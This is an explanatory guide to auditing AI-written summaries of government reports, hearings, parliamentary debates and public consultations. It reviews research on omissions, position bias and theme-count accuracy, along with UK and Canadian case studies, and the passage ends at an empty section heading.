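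In preliminary tests, the systems classified 48 to 54 per cent of the claims correctly. Random guessing among six equally common categories would get about 17 per cent right. *The Mirage of Grounded AI*, an AI-written account of the report on the site Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, puts accuracy at 75 to 80 per cent when the systems only had to choose between true and false. If that is correct, much of the difficulty was in identifying the kind of fault.

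The model only needs to flag a sentence, not identify the exact category, because a person will then look at it. The auditor can make the task easier by giving the model only the source passage that corresponds to the sentence. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a similar test in which 15 models did poorly at choosing among six labels for more than 6,000 political claims, but did better when given carefully selected evidence.

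In other ways the auditor's task is harder than RAND's. A reworded finding may be literally true and mislead only by what it implies. A score for labelling claims also does not measure how many faulty sentences a model would miss in a real brief, or how many sound ones it would flag.

The evidence is more favourable when a model compares two short texts side by side. Belem and colleagues asked 129 people which of two versions of a sentence sounded more certain. GPT-5.4-mini matched the group's average view better than a typical participant did, with a correlation of 0.47 against 0.34. The low figures show how much people disagree about certainty. Older software that scored each text separately did worse. The researchers had the model judge each pair twice, reversing the order the second time, because models can favour whichever text comes first.

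Results in cancer research are also encouraging. In *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, GPT models pointed out conclusions that did not match the rest of a trial's abstract. *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* reports that a panel of models could identify facts in a summary that needed checking against the source. Both papers describe the models as an aid to human checking. In Fox and colleagues' tests on medical notes, models used as judges noticed altered statements far more reliably than missing ones, so a model is probably more useful for this step of the audit than for the last one.

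An office can therefore have a model go through the pairs of sentences first and quote the words that differ. A person should still read every pair that concerns a finding of weight 3, even if the model hasn't flagged it.

### Comparing the wording line by line

For each finding in the brief, the auditor compares the source's wording with the brief's on six points. The source's wording includes any qualification on the finding list, so the auditor reads F3 (lead time) together with F6 (three floods).

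| Point | Audit report | Brief |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Average lead time | Residents |
| Number | From 4 to 7 hours, on average | Seven hours |
| Tense | "Rose" | "Gives" |
| Hedge | The figure rests on three floods | None |
| Cause | None stated | The scheme |
| Recommendation | None | None |

The subject is whoever or whatever the claim covers. "Residents" sounds like everyone in the region, but warnings did not reach 9 per cent of households overall and 42 per cent in the two poorest districts.

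For numbers, the auditor checks whether the brief still identifies averages as averages and still gives ranges, baselines and sample sizes. Three floods with 3, 6 and 12 hours' warning would average 7 hours, so "seven hours" might not describe any actual flood. The brief also omits the starting figure of 4 hours, so readers can't tell how large the improvement was.

A change of tense matters when it turns a record of past events into a prediction. Changing "rose" to "gives" implies that the next flood will be like the last three, when "rose" describes only what has happened so far.

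Hedges include words such as "may" and "suggests" as well as statements about weak evidence. Policy reports often draw on social science, which tends to contain many hedges that a summary could drop. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) used a language model to rate the strength of claims in different fields and found the weakest claims in the humanities and social sciences. The auditor should also note any hedge the brief has added, since it can make a firm finding sound doubtful.

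To check whether a summary has added a causal claim, the auditor looks for verbs such as "gives", "reduces" and "leads to", then checks whether the source makes the same claim. According to the audit report, lead time rose while the scheme was running. But the recent floods may have built up more slowly, in which case the old system would also have given longer warnings.

The brief's sentence about lead time neither adds nor drops a recommendation. In the earlier flood barrier example, however, "Inspectors identified maintenance needs at three barriers" changes the subject from cracks to needs and drops the call for repairs before winter. A reviewer can find this softened wording without measuring tone by checking whether the subject has changed and whether a recommendation has been added or dropped.

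The sentence about lead time has changed on five of the six points, but a change is not automatically a fault. The auditor next searches the source for anything that supports the brief's version. If a later chapter explains that new river gauges detected rising water three hours sooner than the old ones could, the causal claim is sound and the auditor notes the page. If nothing supports the new wording, the auditor asks whether it might change the reader's decision, the same test used for setting weights. A minister might well extend the scheme if promised seven hours but hesitate if given an average from three floods, so this sentence has to be corrected. A harmless change, such as "is associated" for "was associated", can stay.

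On the finding list, the auditor changes F3 to "partly present" because the starting figure is missing, and leaves F6 as "absent". The auditor also writes "too broad" next to F3 and copies both versions of the finding, so the brief's owner can see the problem without opening the report.

The corrected sentence, "Lead time averaged 7 hours over three floods, up from 4", is only four words longer than the original. It restores the average, the baseline and the number of floods, and leaves out any claim about the cause.

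A person should make such corrections and then leave the text unchanged. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) found that models significantly changed the meaning of people's essays even when told to edit only the grammar. If someone has a model polish the corrected brief, the auditor has to compare the sentences again.

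## Checking summaries of hearings and debates

A committee may hear six witnesses in a morning, and a brief can cover all the main topics while omitting one witness or attributing one witness's view to another. An auditor therefore has to check who made each point as well as what was said.

Another risk is a position effect, where how well a summary reports content depends on where that content appeared in the source. Models may report the start or end of a long text better than the middle, so the order of speaking can determine whether a witness's testimony reaches the minister. *On Context Utilization in Summarization with Large Language Models* (2023) found a stronger effect in two Llama 2 models before they were trained as chatbots than afterward, which suggests that models learn it from their initial training text. Articles and reports often put their main points at the start or end,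 but hearing transcripts have no such convention.

### The European Parliament study

*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence. It covers 50 debates from 2005 and 2006, with 1,242 speeches by 708 speakers from seven party groups. Five models summarised each debate using four methods, each applied to both the official English translation and the original multilingual transcript, which produced 2,000 summaries.

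To check whether a summary represented a given speaker, the researchers tried to reconstruct the speech from it. They gave another model, Qwen3, the summary and the speaker's name, and had it extract whatever the summary contained about that person's issues, position, arguments and proposals. They then compared the result with the actual speech. The two would not match if the summary had left the speaker out or credited them with someone else's view.

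For a debate with $n$ speeches, the score is

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{BERTScore}(x_i, \hat{x}_i)$$

where $x_i$ is a speech and $\hat{x}_i$ is its reconstruction. BERTScore uses a language model to compare the meanings of the words in two texts. Three experts checked the reconstructions for 30 speakers and found them 96 per cent accurate. When the team repeated the step with other models, the scores correlated at 0.74 or higher.

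An invented debate about office spending shows why the researchers scored each speaker separately. John wants to spend more on doughnuts, Paul calls the proposal a waste of money, and Ringo would rather buy pastries. The table compares the speaker-by-speaker score with two ordinary scores that cover the whole text at once. ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of words.

| Summary of the debate | ROUGE-2 | BERTScore, whole text | BERTScore, speaker by speaker |
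|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| John's and Paul's opinions swapped | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Ringo left out | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Accurate, but in different words | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

A summary that wrongly has John opposing the doughnuts and Paul supporting them scores higher than an accurate paraphrase on both ordinary scores, because it contains nearly all the right words, even though it attaches them to the wrong people. The speaker-by-speaker score puts the paraphrase ahead of both faulty summaries, but only by 0.05 or 0.06. It would therefore be a weak basis for passing or failing a single brief, and is more useful for comparing averages over hundreds of speeches.

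### Speaking order, language and party

The researchers estimated how the score changes over the course of a debate with a regression:

$$\ln\frac{\mu}{1-\mu} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x + \beta_2 x^2$$

Here $\mu$ is the expected score and $x$ is the speaker's place in the debate, from 0 for the first to 1 for the last. The squared term lets the curve dip in the middle. For Claude Sonnet 4, the coefficients are −0.174, −4.410 and 3.311, which gives an expected score of 0.46 at the start of a debate and 0.17 halfway through. The same calculation for all five models, with a plain request for a summary, gives these scores:

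| Model | First speaker | Middle of the debate | Last speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

The order effect was weakest in GPT-5. The two Claude models favoured early speakers, while the small models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, favoured late ones and omitted many middle speakers entirely. An office that compared GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 only on how they reported the opening speaker would see almost no difference, but for a speaker halfway through the debate, GPT-5's expected score is more than twice as high.

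The speaker's language mattered less than speaking order. The team sorted languages by their number of Wikipedia articles, as a rough guide to how much text in each language a model was trained on. Speakers of the less common languages scored lower, even when the model worked from the official English translation. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the translations had already lost some content, since the Parliament often translates through a third language. But part of the gap may come from the measurement, because the scoring software compared each English reconstruction with the speech in its original language, and such software is less reliable in less common languages.

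The Claude summaries also represented speakers from left-of-centre groups more fully than others, and so did Phi-4's after a different method reduced its order effect. The gap was mainly in recall, the part of BERTScore that reflects how much of a speech reappears in the summary. The models included less of what speakers from other parties said, but did not clearly misrepresent it more often. The regression controlled for speaking order but not for the length or language of a speech, so it doesn't prove that the models responded to politics itself.

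### Objections that disappear

A summary can name every speaker and still give a false impression of how contested a proposal was. In a follow-up with a fourth researcher, Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, drew debates as networks of arguments that support or attack each provision of a resolution. Every provision starts with a strength of 0.5, and the arguments move it:

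$$\text{strength} = 0.5 + 0.5\,(v^{+} - v^{-})$$

Here $v^{+}$ is the combined strength of the supporting arguments and $v^{-}$ that of the attacking ones. Each argument starts at 0.2, and two of them combine to 0.36, because their overlap counts only once. A provision with two arguments on each side therefore stays at 0.5. If a summary drops both attacking arguments, the provision's strength rises to 0.68, even though every remaining sentence is accurate.

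In one debate, members discussed whether to continue a programme to improve regulation. The provision had a strength of 0.47 in the transcript, 0.54 in Claude Sonnet's summary and 0.89 in Claude Haiku's. Sonnet's summary kept five supporting arguments and six objections, while Haiku's kept three supporting arguments and one objection. Haiku's summary made a disputed proposal look popular, but readers could not have detected this from the ordinary score, BERTScore, which was 0.84 for both summaries.

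The team scored only two debates in this way, as a proof of concept. Claude Haiku also classified which arguments supported or attacked others, and it had matched human judgement on just 68 per cent of test pairs. An auditor can apply the idea without the network by counting the arguments for and against each proposal in the transcript and then in the brief.

### Equal attention and merging by theme

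Cunningham and colleagues added an instruction to give all speakers equal attention. It made no significant difference to the order effect in any of the five models, and in GPT-5 it lowered the scores of both early and late speakers.

Changing the procedure to a form of hierarchical merging worked better. The model first summarised each speech on its own, using a template with a headline, the issue, the position, the arguments, the proposals and two or three quotations. It then wrote one summary of all the issues, one of the positions, one of the arguments and one of the proposals, and merged these four into the final text.

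Merging by theme made scores more even across speaking positions in all five models. In the study's regression, the expected score of a speaker in the middle of a debate rose from 0.17 to 0.26 with Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.08 to 0.15 with Phi-4. With Claude Sonnet 4, however, the first speaker's score fell from 0.46 to 0.38. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the first speaker's score fell from 0.35 to 0.26 while the middle speaker's rose only from 0.18 to 0.21, so most of the levelling came from lower scores for early speakers. The method did not reliably help speakers of less common languages.

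*On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (Wan, Vig and colleagues, 2024), presented at the NAACL conference on language technology in 2025, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The researchers tested GPT-4o and other models of that period on news, scientific papers and collections of up to 100 documents. On four of the six datasets, most models summarized the middle documents less faithfully than the first and last.

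Moving the most important documents within the input also changed the faithfulness of GPT-4o's summaries. Its average score across five collections changed by only 3 to 4 points out of 100, but on the largest collection, with about 88,000 words per input, it scored 62.7 when the important documents came first and 84.6 when they came last. A summary of a year of hearings produced in one go may therefore be less faithful if the most important sessions came early.

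In this study, instructions helped moderately. Telling GPT-4o to focus on the top or bottom documents tended to make its summaries more faithful to them, but telling it to focus on the middle documents did so on only two of five collections. Hierarchical merging and incremental updating both produced less faithful summaries than a plain request on every collection.

The results may conflict partly because the teams measured different things. Wan and colleagues compared each summary sentence with the document that best supported it, so that coverage would not affect the score. A summary could therefore omit the middle document without scoring lower. In the European Parliament study, by contrast, a speaker missing from the summary scored close to zero. Both results could be right if merging brings more speakers into a summary but also introduces more mistakes about them.

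Cunningham and colleagues have a different explanation. They argue that merging works when the parts are meaningful units, such as a complete speech sorted into positions and arguments, and fails when they are arbitrary chunks. They point out that, in earlier tests, merging improved summaries of scientific papers, which have a fixed structure, and harmed summaries of everything else.

This can't be the whole answer, because the NAACL study also used natural units, either complete news articles or sections of papers, and merging hurt there too, even with the scientific papers. The thematic step is a more plausible explanation. When the parliamentary team kept the same template but merged the speeches without sorting them by theme, the order effect did not change significantly in the Claude models, and the two small models favoured the last speakers even more. Nobody seems to have tried the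 thematic step on the NAACL material, so this remains a guess.

Merging by theme is worth trying when a hearing has many speakers and the brief has to represent most of them. The extra steps can introduce errors, so someone should check each attributed view in the final text against the transcript, not the intermediate summaries.

### Evidence for a smaller effect

Rahimi, Sajjad and colleagues (2025), in *Not Lost After All*, doubt that models neglect the middle of a source. They argue that earlier studies were poor at tracing a summary's content back to the source. Those studies often looked for word pairs shared by the two texts, which fails when a model paraphrases. On one set of news summaries, 50 per cent of the source sentences this method picked out were correct, compared with 78 per cent for software that compares whole sentences by meaning.

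With the better tracing, the general dip in the middle disappeared. Models took somewhat more from the later parts of news articles and chats than human summarisers did. On long American government reports, GPT-3.5 and Llama drew on each part about as much as people did. If an office's sources are more like these reports than like scientific papers, the risk for ordinary written reports may be modest.

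The researchers also joined two documents and swapped their order, using five models that were all small or old. The swap changed the number of sentences the models drew on from a document by at most 0.84, which the researchers call modest. But in one case the number fell by about a quarter, from 3.41 to 2.58, which could mean losing one of a witness's three important findings.

Results for conversations are similarly mixed. *PoSum-Bench* (Sun, Delphin-Poulat and colleagues, 2025) measured whether summaries favoured the beginning or the end of 2,773 conversations, including 500 meetings of American city governments. Ten small models showed a clear preference in short dialogues and almost none in long meetings. Sun and colleagues warn against taking the result for long meetings as good news, because a summary that covers little of a meeting may hide any preference. Their score is also the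 difference between preference for the start and preference for the end, so a summary that kept both ends and dropped the middle could look balanced.

Two studies of shorter news texts also disagree. In *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, Ma (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise 40 sets of three articles on abortion, one in favour of abortion rights, one neutral and one opposed. The model summarised each set in all six possible orders, with instructions to represent every side fairly. The summaries more closely resembled whichever article came first, by 0.02 to 0.04 on BERTScore. Resemblance did not differ between the second and third positions.

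Position accounted for 4 to 7 per cent of the variation in the scores. Word overlap and a test of factual support showed no significant effect. Ma concludes that the model tends to adopt the first article's vocabulary and argumentative structure, and that those two measures detect this shift in framing weakly or not at all. The experiment used only one model and one topic, but if the same happens with hearings, a brief could describe everyone else's evidence in the first witness's terms, and a count of findings would not reveal it.

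Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, tested 13 open models on sets of political news articles totaling fewer than 5,000 words. They tried four input orders and found no significant effect on the quality or political balance of the summaries. The texts were about as short as Ma's, so length does not explain why the results differ, though the two studies used different models and mostly different measures.

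### A test on local government meetings

The Columbia Journalism Review (CJR), an American magazine about the press, arranged a test of ordinary chatbots on meeting records, which none of the studies above did. For CJR's *I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism* (2025), a team gave transcripts and minutes of local government meetings in Georgia, Ohio and New York to ChatGPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Perplexity Pro. The team tried three prompts for a short summary of about 200 words and three for a long one of about 500, and ran each prompt five times.

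All the tools except Gemini wrote better short summaries than the team did, with more facts and almost no invented ones. The tools' long summaries were much worse, with only about half the facts in the human versions and more invented ones. A person needed three to four hours for each summary, while the tools took about a minute.

A short summary probably needs only the main decisions, which are stated plainly in the minutes. A longer one has to select from the details of what each speaker said over hours of discussion, so asking for more words doesn't guarantee a fuller brief. A detailed prompt didn't guarantee one either. The simplest request for a short summary produced the most accurate results overall, ahead of a prompt that asked who had spoken and about what.

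The test covered three places and used models that are now old. The team judged the long versions against its own summaries, so the missing half was facts the team had thought worth including. CJR did not report whether the missing facts came from particular parts of the meetings.

### Applying the parliamentary results to other hearings

The European Parliament debates are from 2005 and 2006 because the study needed official translations of the transcripts, which the Parliament stopped publishing after that term. The form of the speeches matters more than their age. A debate in the sample had about 25 speeches, mostly prepared statements, whereas a committee may question six witnesses for half an hour each. A model has more chances to include a witness who speaks that long in its summary, but the transcript is also longer.

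BERTScore measures similarity of meaning, which is only a proxy for accuracy. It can give a decent score to a reconstruction that turns "nobody has tested the backup power" into "somebody has tested the backup power". A low score may also reflect sensible shortening. A 500-word brief on 25 speeches has room for only 20 words on each, too few to closely match a whole speech. The differences between speakers' scores are therefore more informative than the scores themselves.

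The study also left the speeches in their original order. Debates in the European Parliament usually open with the member responsible for the report under discussion and close with a reply from the European Commission. Speakers at either end may deserve some of their advantage, because what they said mattered more.

Cunningham and colleagues require equal accuracy for speakers regardless of party, language or speaking order. That standard is reasonable for a public record, which citizens use to learn what their representatives said. A minister's brief has a different purpose and need not represent everyone equally. If five witnesses praise the flood-warning scheme in general terms and an engineer reports that nobody has tested the backup power at 9 of the 30 stations, the brief should give most of its space to the engineer.

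Another possible standard is to include every parliamentary group without treating speakers as equals. *Who Speaks Matters* (Tritella, Pozzi and Palmonari, 2026) presents a system built for the Italian Chamber of Deputies that aims to do this. For each group, the system selects the member with the most authority on the topic, based on factors such as committee seats, earlier speeches and bills signed. It also copies quotations word for word from the transcript.

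On 15 policy topics, the system included 97 per cent of the groups, and all its quotations were genuine. Google's NotebookLM scored 95 per cent on both measures. Six experts who compared the answers without knowing which system wrote them preferred the new system's coverage of sources by 5.7 to 1, but liked NotebookLM's prose better. For a hearing, though, ranking by authority would put a resident who never received a warning below the official who runs the scheme, even if the resident's evidence was more important.

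Whichever standard an office adopts, the timing of a witness's testimony is not a reason to leave it out. The auditor needs a way to tell whether a finding was omitted because of where it came in the hearing or because of its content.

### Counting each witness's findings

The auditor adds the witness's name to each line of the usual finding list, marks which findings are in the brief, and then calculates coverage separately for each witness. In the extreme case, the summary leaves out a part of the conversation, which *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a scheme for classifying errors in summaries of conversations, calls a "missed turn".

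An uneven count is a reason to look closer but is not necessarily a fault, because a witness with no findings of weight 3 may deserve only a mention. The auditor also checks that the brief gives the right name and the right side of the argument for everyone it mentions, since a swap like John's and Paul's does not change the count.

### Shuffling the order

The auditor tests whether a witness's position in the hearing caused an omission by having the model summarise the hearing again with the witnesses in a different order. Cao, Raman and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Multimodal Long-form Summarization*, applied this idea to the annual reports of American companies. Most of the content they could trace in the summaries came from the opening pages, which might mean that the models favoured the start or that the start mattered most.

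They therefore shuffled the paragraphs. Claude 2 still chose much of the material that had originally been near the beginning, so it was apparently selecting that material for its importance rather than its position. GPT-4 still favoured whatever came first, even though the order was now arbitrary. Both models are long out of date, but the same test works on any model.

In a hearing, the auditor should move each witness's whole testimony, including the questions and answers, and keep the names attached, because shuffling single sentences would make the testimony incoherent. Even moving whole testimonies loses some meaning if a witness refers to earlier evidence, so the test suits separate testimonies better than a debate in which speakers answer one another.

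Suppose six witnesses give evidence on the flood-warning scheme. The auditor can place each witness once near the start, once in the middle and once near the end by using three orders: the original, one that begins with the third witness, and one that begins with the fifth. In each new order, the witnesses who originally spoke before the new opener move to the back. The instruction and word limit stay the same. A few facts will differ between runs even when the order is unchanged, so the auditor runs each order three times. The table shows how many of the three runs each finding appeared in.

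| Witness, in the original order | Finding | Weight | Near the start | In the middle | Near the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of the scheme | Lead time rose from 4 to 7 hours | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Finance official | Cost 12 per cent over budget | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Engineer | Backup power untested at 9 of 30 stations | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Charity worker | Warnings reached 58 per cent in the poorest districts | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
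| Hydrologist | Lead-time figure rests on three floods | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Residents' group | False alarms doubled | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The engineer originally spoke third, in the middle of the hearing, and all three summaries made from that order omitted the finding about backup power. When the engineer spoke first, all three summaries included it. The change in speaking order probably caused the difference. If order had no effect and each summary had an even chance of including the finding, this exact split would occur once in 64 times.

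The hydrologist's caveat never appeared, so moving it would not help. The model may give caveats low priority, or the instruction may not make clear that the minister needs them. The result for the residents' group could easily be chance.

To judge the tool as a whole, the auditor adds up the columns. Near the start, 14 of a possible 18 mentions survived, compared with 8 in the middle:

$$\text{position effect} = \frac{14}{18} - \frac{8}{18} \approx 33 \text{ percentage points}$$

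One hearing is not enough to establish such a figure, because the three runs of each order produce similar results and one odd finding can shift the total. With forty findings, at least one clean split like the engineer's could well occur by chance. An office should pool results from several hearings before it changes its tool or method, and repeat the test when the supplier updates the model.

Marking nine summaries takes time, so for a single brief the auditor can limit the test to findings of weight 3 that are missing from the original. A person, not a model, should then add the missing findings to the brief. When Wan and colleagues had GPT-4o merge the shuffled versions to even out the effect, the merged summaries were less faithful than those from a single plain request.

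## Checking summaries of public consultations

Counting findings witness by witness works for a committee that has heard six people. In a public consultation, a government invites anyone to comment on a proposal, and thousands may reply in writing. UK departments run around 600 consultations a year, and some receive more than 100,000 responses, according to *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025).

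Offices use AI to produce two kinds of summary from these responses. A theme count sorts the responses into themes, such as "cost" or "false alarms", and gives the number of people who raised each one. A written account describes in prose what people said. An auditor can check a theme count one response at a time, but a written account has no line for each respondent, so it is much harder to tell whose views it leaves out. Ministers usually receive a written account, often supported by a theme count.

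### Theme counts

The Incubator for AI, a technical team in the UK government, built Consult to count the themes in consultation responses. DSIT, the UK's technology ministry, set out the steps in a record published in May 2025. A language model labels each response as for or against the proposal, suggests themes from batches of responses, merges duplicates and rewords the themes to sound neutral. Officials can change the list of themes before the model marks which ones each response raises.

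Makinson and colleagues tested Consult on a Scottish consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. The Scottish Government's *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures* records responses from 2,075 individuals and 132 organisations. Six officials split the responses between them, reviewed the themes Consult had marked for each response and corrected any they disagreed with.

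The main measure was the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the tool's themes that the reviewer accepted, and recall is the share of the reviewer's themes that the tool found.

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose a response about the flood-warning scheme mentions false alarms, cost and untested backup power, and the tool marks only false alarms and cost. Precision is 1, recall is two-thirds and F1 is 0.8. The score for the whole consultation is the average F1 over all responses, excluding those with no themes. Consult scored 0.76, and the reviewers changed nothing in 60 per cent of responses. Makinson and colleagues call this generally good, but in the flood example the tool scored 0.8 while missing the untested backup power, which is the point the minister most needs.

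People also disagree about themes, so expecting a score of 1 is unrealistic. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) measured this disagreement for a consultation on health and disability benefits, in which 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) covers a similar tool and also compares it with researchers who had not seen its output.

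| Comparison | Had people seen the tool's choices? | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Consult and one reviewer, cosmetic procedures | Yes | 0.76 |
| Consult and one reviewer, benefits | Yes | 0.82 |
| Two reviewers with each other, benefits | Yes | 0.71 |
| CAT and researchers, 11 questions | No | 0.75 |
| CAT and researchers, 7 questions from live consultations | Yes | 0.93 |

The Incubator for AI concludes that Consult agrees with people more than they agree with each other. However, both reviewers started from Consult's choices. This favours the tool, because two people who correct the same draft in different places end up further from each other than either is from the draft. CAT's scores also suggest that people tend to leave a tool's choices alone, although differences between the two sets of questions may explain part of the gap. An office that wants a fair score should have people mark a sample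 of responses before seeing the tool's choices.

Makinson and colleagues found that Consult and human reviewers ranked themes almost identically. They argue that errors on single responses hardly matter, because policy depends mainly on which themes are most common. Yet in the question they chose as an illustration, the top two themes changed places. Consult found one theme in 318 responses and another in 277, while the reviewers found them in 250 and 329. A brief based on Consult's counts would have named the wrong theme as the most common. On four of the six questions, a single theme also moved four or five places in the ranking.

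Consult performed worst at flagging responses that raised themes missing from its list. It marked responses as "Other" 47 times, while the reviewers used that label for new themes 793 times. Some of the 793 were mistakes, and the reviewers later thought that an earlier, longer list from Consult had covered most of the missing themes. Many of these themes therefore seem to have been lost when the list was shortened, so the longer list is worth keeping for an audit.

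The reviewers also used "Other" for responses that were simply negative, because no theme fitted them. This may be because the themes were worded neutrally. One of DSIT's examples of a theme is "freedom of choice", and from a count of 200 for that theme, a reader could not tell whether those people thought the proposal protected their freedom or threatened it. An auditor should ask for separate counts for supporters and opponents.

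### Reports that lose the numbers

Some tools produce a written report directly and can leave out the numbers. PlanAI, which Greater Cambridge's planning service developed with the University of Liverpool, summarises comments on local plans, the documents that guide building in an area. In its first trial, it cut the time for analysing responses from around 18.5 hours to about 16 minutes.

Five more planning authorities then tried it. *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (July 2026), from MHCLG, the ministry responsible for planning in England, describes what they learned. At first, some of the thematic reports did not distinguish issues raised by many people from those raised by few, and the teams had to adjust the tool. Even if every statement in such a report were accurate, a councillor would not know whether a complaint about traffic came from a few residents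 or hundreds.

The trials also show why an auditor should check how responses were counted. Greenwich received 3,000 comments from 600 respondents, an average of five each, so a theme that appears in 300 comments might come from 300 people or from far fewer. The Greenwich team also found that the tool had attached some comments to the wrong policies. In Greater Cambridge's latest consultation, around 5 per cent of respondents opted out of AI, and officers analysed their responses by hand. Someone has to confirm that the final totals include those respondents.

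### An audit of Canada's AI consultation

Canada asked the public 26 questions for its AI Strategy and received more than 64,600 answers from 11,383 people. The government sorted the answers with several language models, had people review the work at several stages, and drew on the results for a public report. Mahajan (2026), in *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, checked the report's six-sentence summaries of two topics against the original responses. The topics were education and skills, with 2,496 usable responses in English, and safe AI and public trust, with 2,757.

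The method turns every text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts have little in common. A participant's coverage is the similarity between their response and the closest of the six sentences:

$$c(i) = \max_{j \in \{1,\ldots,6\}} \cos(e_i, s_j)$$

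Here $e_i$ is the embedding of participant $i$'s response and $s_j$ is the embedding of sentence $j$. The score uses only the best-matching sentence, so a response can score well even if the other five sentences are about something else.

Mahajan classifies a participant as excluded if their coverage is more than one standard deviation below the average:

$$c(i) < \bar{c} - \sigma_c$$

where $\bar{c}$ is the average coverage and $\sigma_c$ is its standard deviation.

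To judge whether the average was good, Mahajan compared it with a baseline. A program picked six participants at random, treated their responses as the six sentences of a summary, and recalculated everyone's coverage. It repeated this 2,000 times.

| | Education and skills | Safe AI and public trust |
|---|---|---|
| Average coverage, official summary | 0.514 | 0.533 |
| Average coverage, six random responses | 0.565 | 0.579 |
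| Official summary compared with random | −9.1% | −8.0% |
| Threshold for exclusion | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Participants excluded | 421 (16.9%) | 422 (15.3%) |

Software also grouped responses with similar content, and GPT-4o-mini named most of the groups after reading ten typical responses from each. The summaries excluded 88.1 per cent of the 193 people in "Distrust in technology and oversight" and 78.6 per cent of the 173 who criticised the way schools adopt technology, but nobody in the groups on workforce skills and on building public trust in AI. Mahajan concludes that the summaries leave out dissent and so create a false impression of consensus.

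### How well the audit's argument holds up

Readers can learn almost nothing about the summaries from the overall exclusion rates. If coverage scores follow a bell curve, about 16 per cent of them always fall below the exclusion threshold, which is one standard deviation below the average. A summary that raised everyone's coverage by the same amount would exclude the same number of people. Rates of 16.9 and 15.3 per cent are roughly what this threshold would produce for any summary.

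The random baseline is more informative, but it compares unlike things, because each random "sentence" is a participant's whole response, with answers to as many as three questions. Such a response can touch on several subjects, and it probably sounds more like other participants' responses than an official's sentence does. Length and style may therefore explain some of the 8 or 9 per cent gap. Mahajan describes using a paraphrased version of the official summary to control for vocabulary, but the main results do not include its score. Mahajan also acknowledges that six random responses would not make a usable policy document.

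More basically, Mahajan's analysis of key phrases cannot distinguish bad faith from ordinary compression. Software extracted about 2,270 phrases from the responses on each topic and 30 from each summary. Most of each summary's phrases also appeared in the responses (77 and 83 per cent), but few of the participants' phrases appeared in the summary (13 and 18 per cent). Mahajan calls this imbalance inconsistent with good-faith compression. But every accurate short summary of a long source has high faithfulness and low coverage, whatever its writer intended, because six sentences cannot include thousands of phrases.

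The audit also can't show that AI caused the gaps. People reviewed the government's process at several stages, and Mahajan did not compare the official summaries with human-written summaries of the same responses. A civil servant limited to six sentences might have left out the same groups.

The claim about dissent is the most important one, and the groups fit it only partly:

| Group | Topic | People | Excluded |
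|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust in technology and oversight | Trust | 193 | 88.1% |
| Critique of educational technology | Education | 173 | 78.6% |
| Trust through transparency and regulation | Trust | 251 | 50.2% |
| Opposition to AI in society | Education | 387 | 40.3% |
| Holistic education and community engagement | Education | 304 | 34.5% |
| Rejection of AI | Trust | 321 | 33.0% |
| Scepticism towards AI in education | Education | 304 | 0.7% |

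Half of the people who wanted trust through transparency and regulation were excluded, although that is a mainstream policy position. Almost none of the people sceptical about AI in education were excluded. The figures for the other groups on trust imply that at most about ten (2.4 per cent) of the 415 people in "Scepticism towards AI trustworthiness" were excluded. One likely reason is that the official summary on trust includes a sentence about both strong scepticism and calls for strict regulation. The summaries covered some kinds of dissent, but others were very different from anything in them.

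That narrower finding holds despite the objections. The same groups came out lowest when Mahajan changed the threshold, and two other embedding models identified the same disadvantaged groups. A separate check supports the finding for one of these groups. GPT-4o-mini judged that the education summary presented the case for workforce skills but not the criticism of educational technology. It also classed five of 20 matched ideas on education, and four of 20 on trust, as softer in the summary than in the responses, mainly where people had expressed urgency, opposition or risk. The model's answers were fairly consistent over five runs, though they could still be wrong.

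Low coverage does not prove that a view is missing, as Mahajan also points out. A summary might turn a prediction that AI will destroy teaching into "concerns about job displacement" and score only moderately even though it reports the worry. The score also depends on how people write. The shortest fifth of responses scored about 0.04 lower than others after adjustment for other features of the text. Of the 2,392 people who answered on both topics, 154 were excluded both times, compared with about 54 expected by chance. Mahajan fears that AI summaries may overlook some citizens on any subject, but the measure may just give low scores to brief or unusual writing.

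The coverage score is most useful to an auditor for choosing which responses to read. An official could read 20 responses from the 193 distrustful people, list the points they make and look for each one in the summary. This takes perhaps an hour and shows whether the summary left those points out, which the score alone does not show.

### Minority opinions across 18 models

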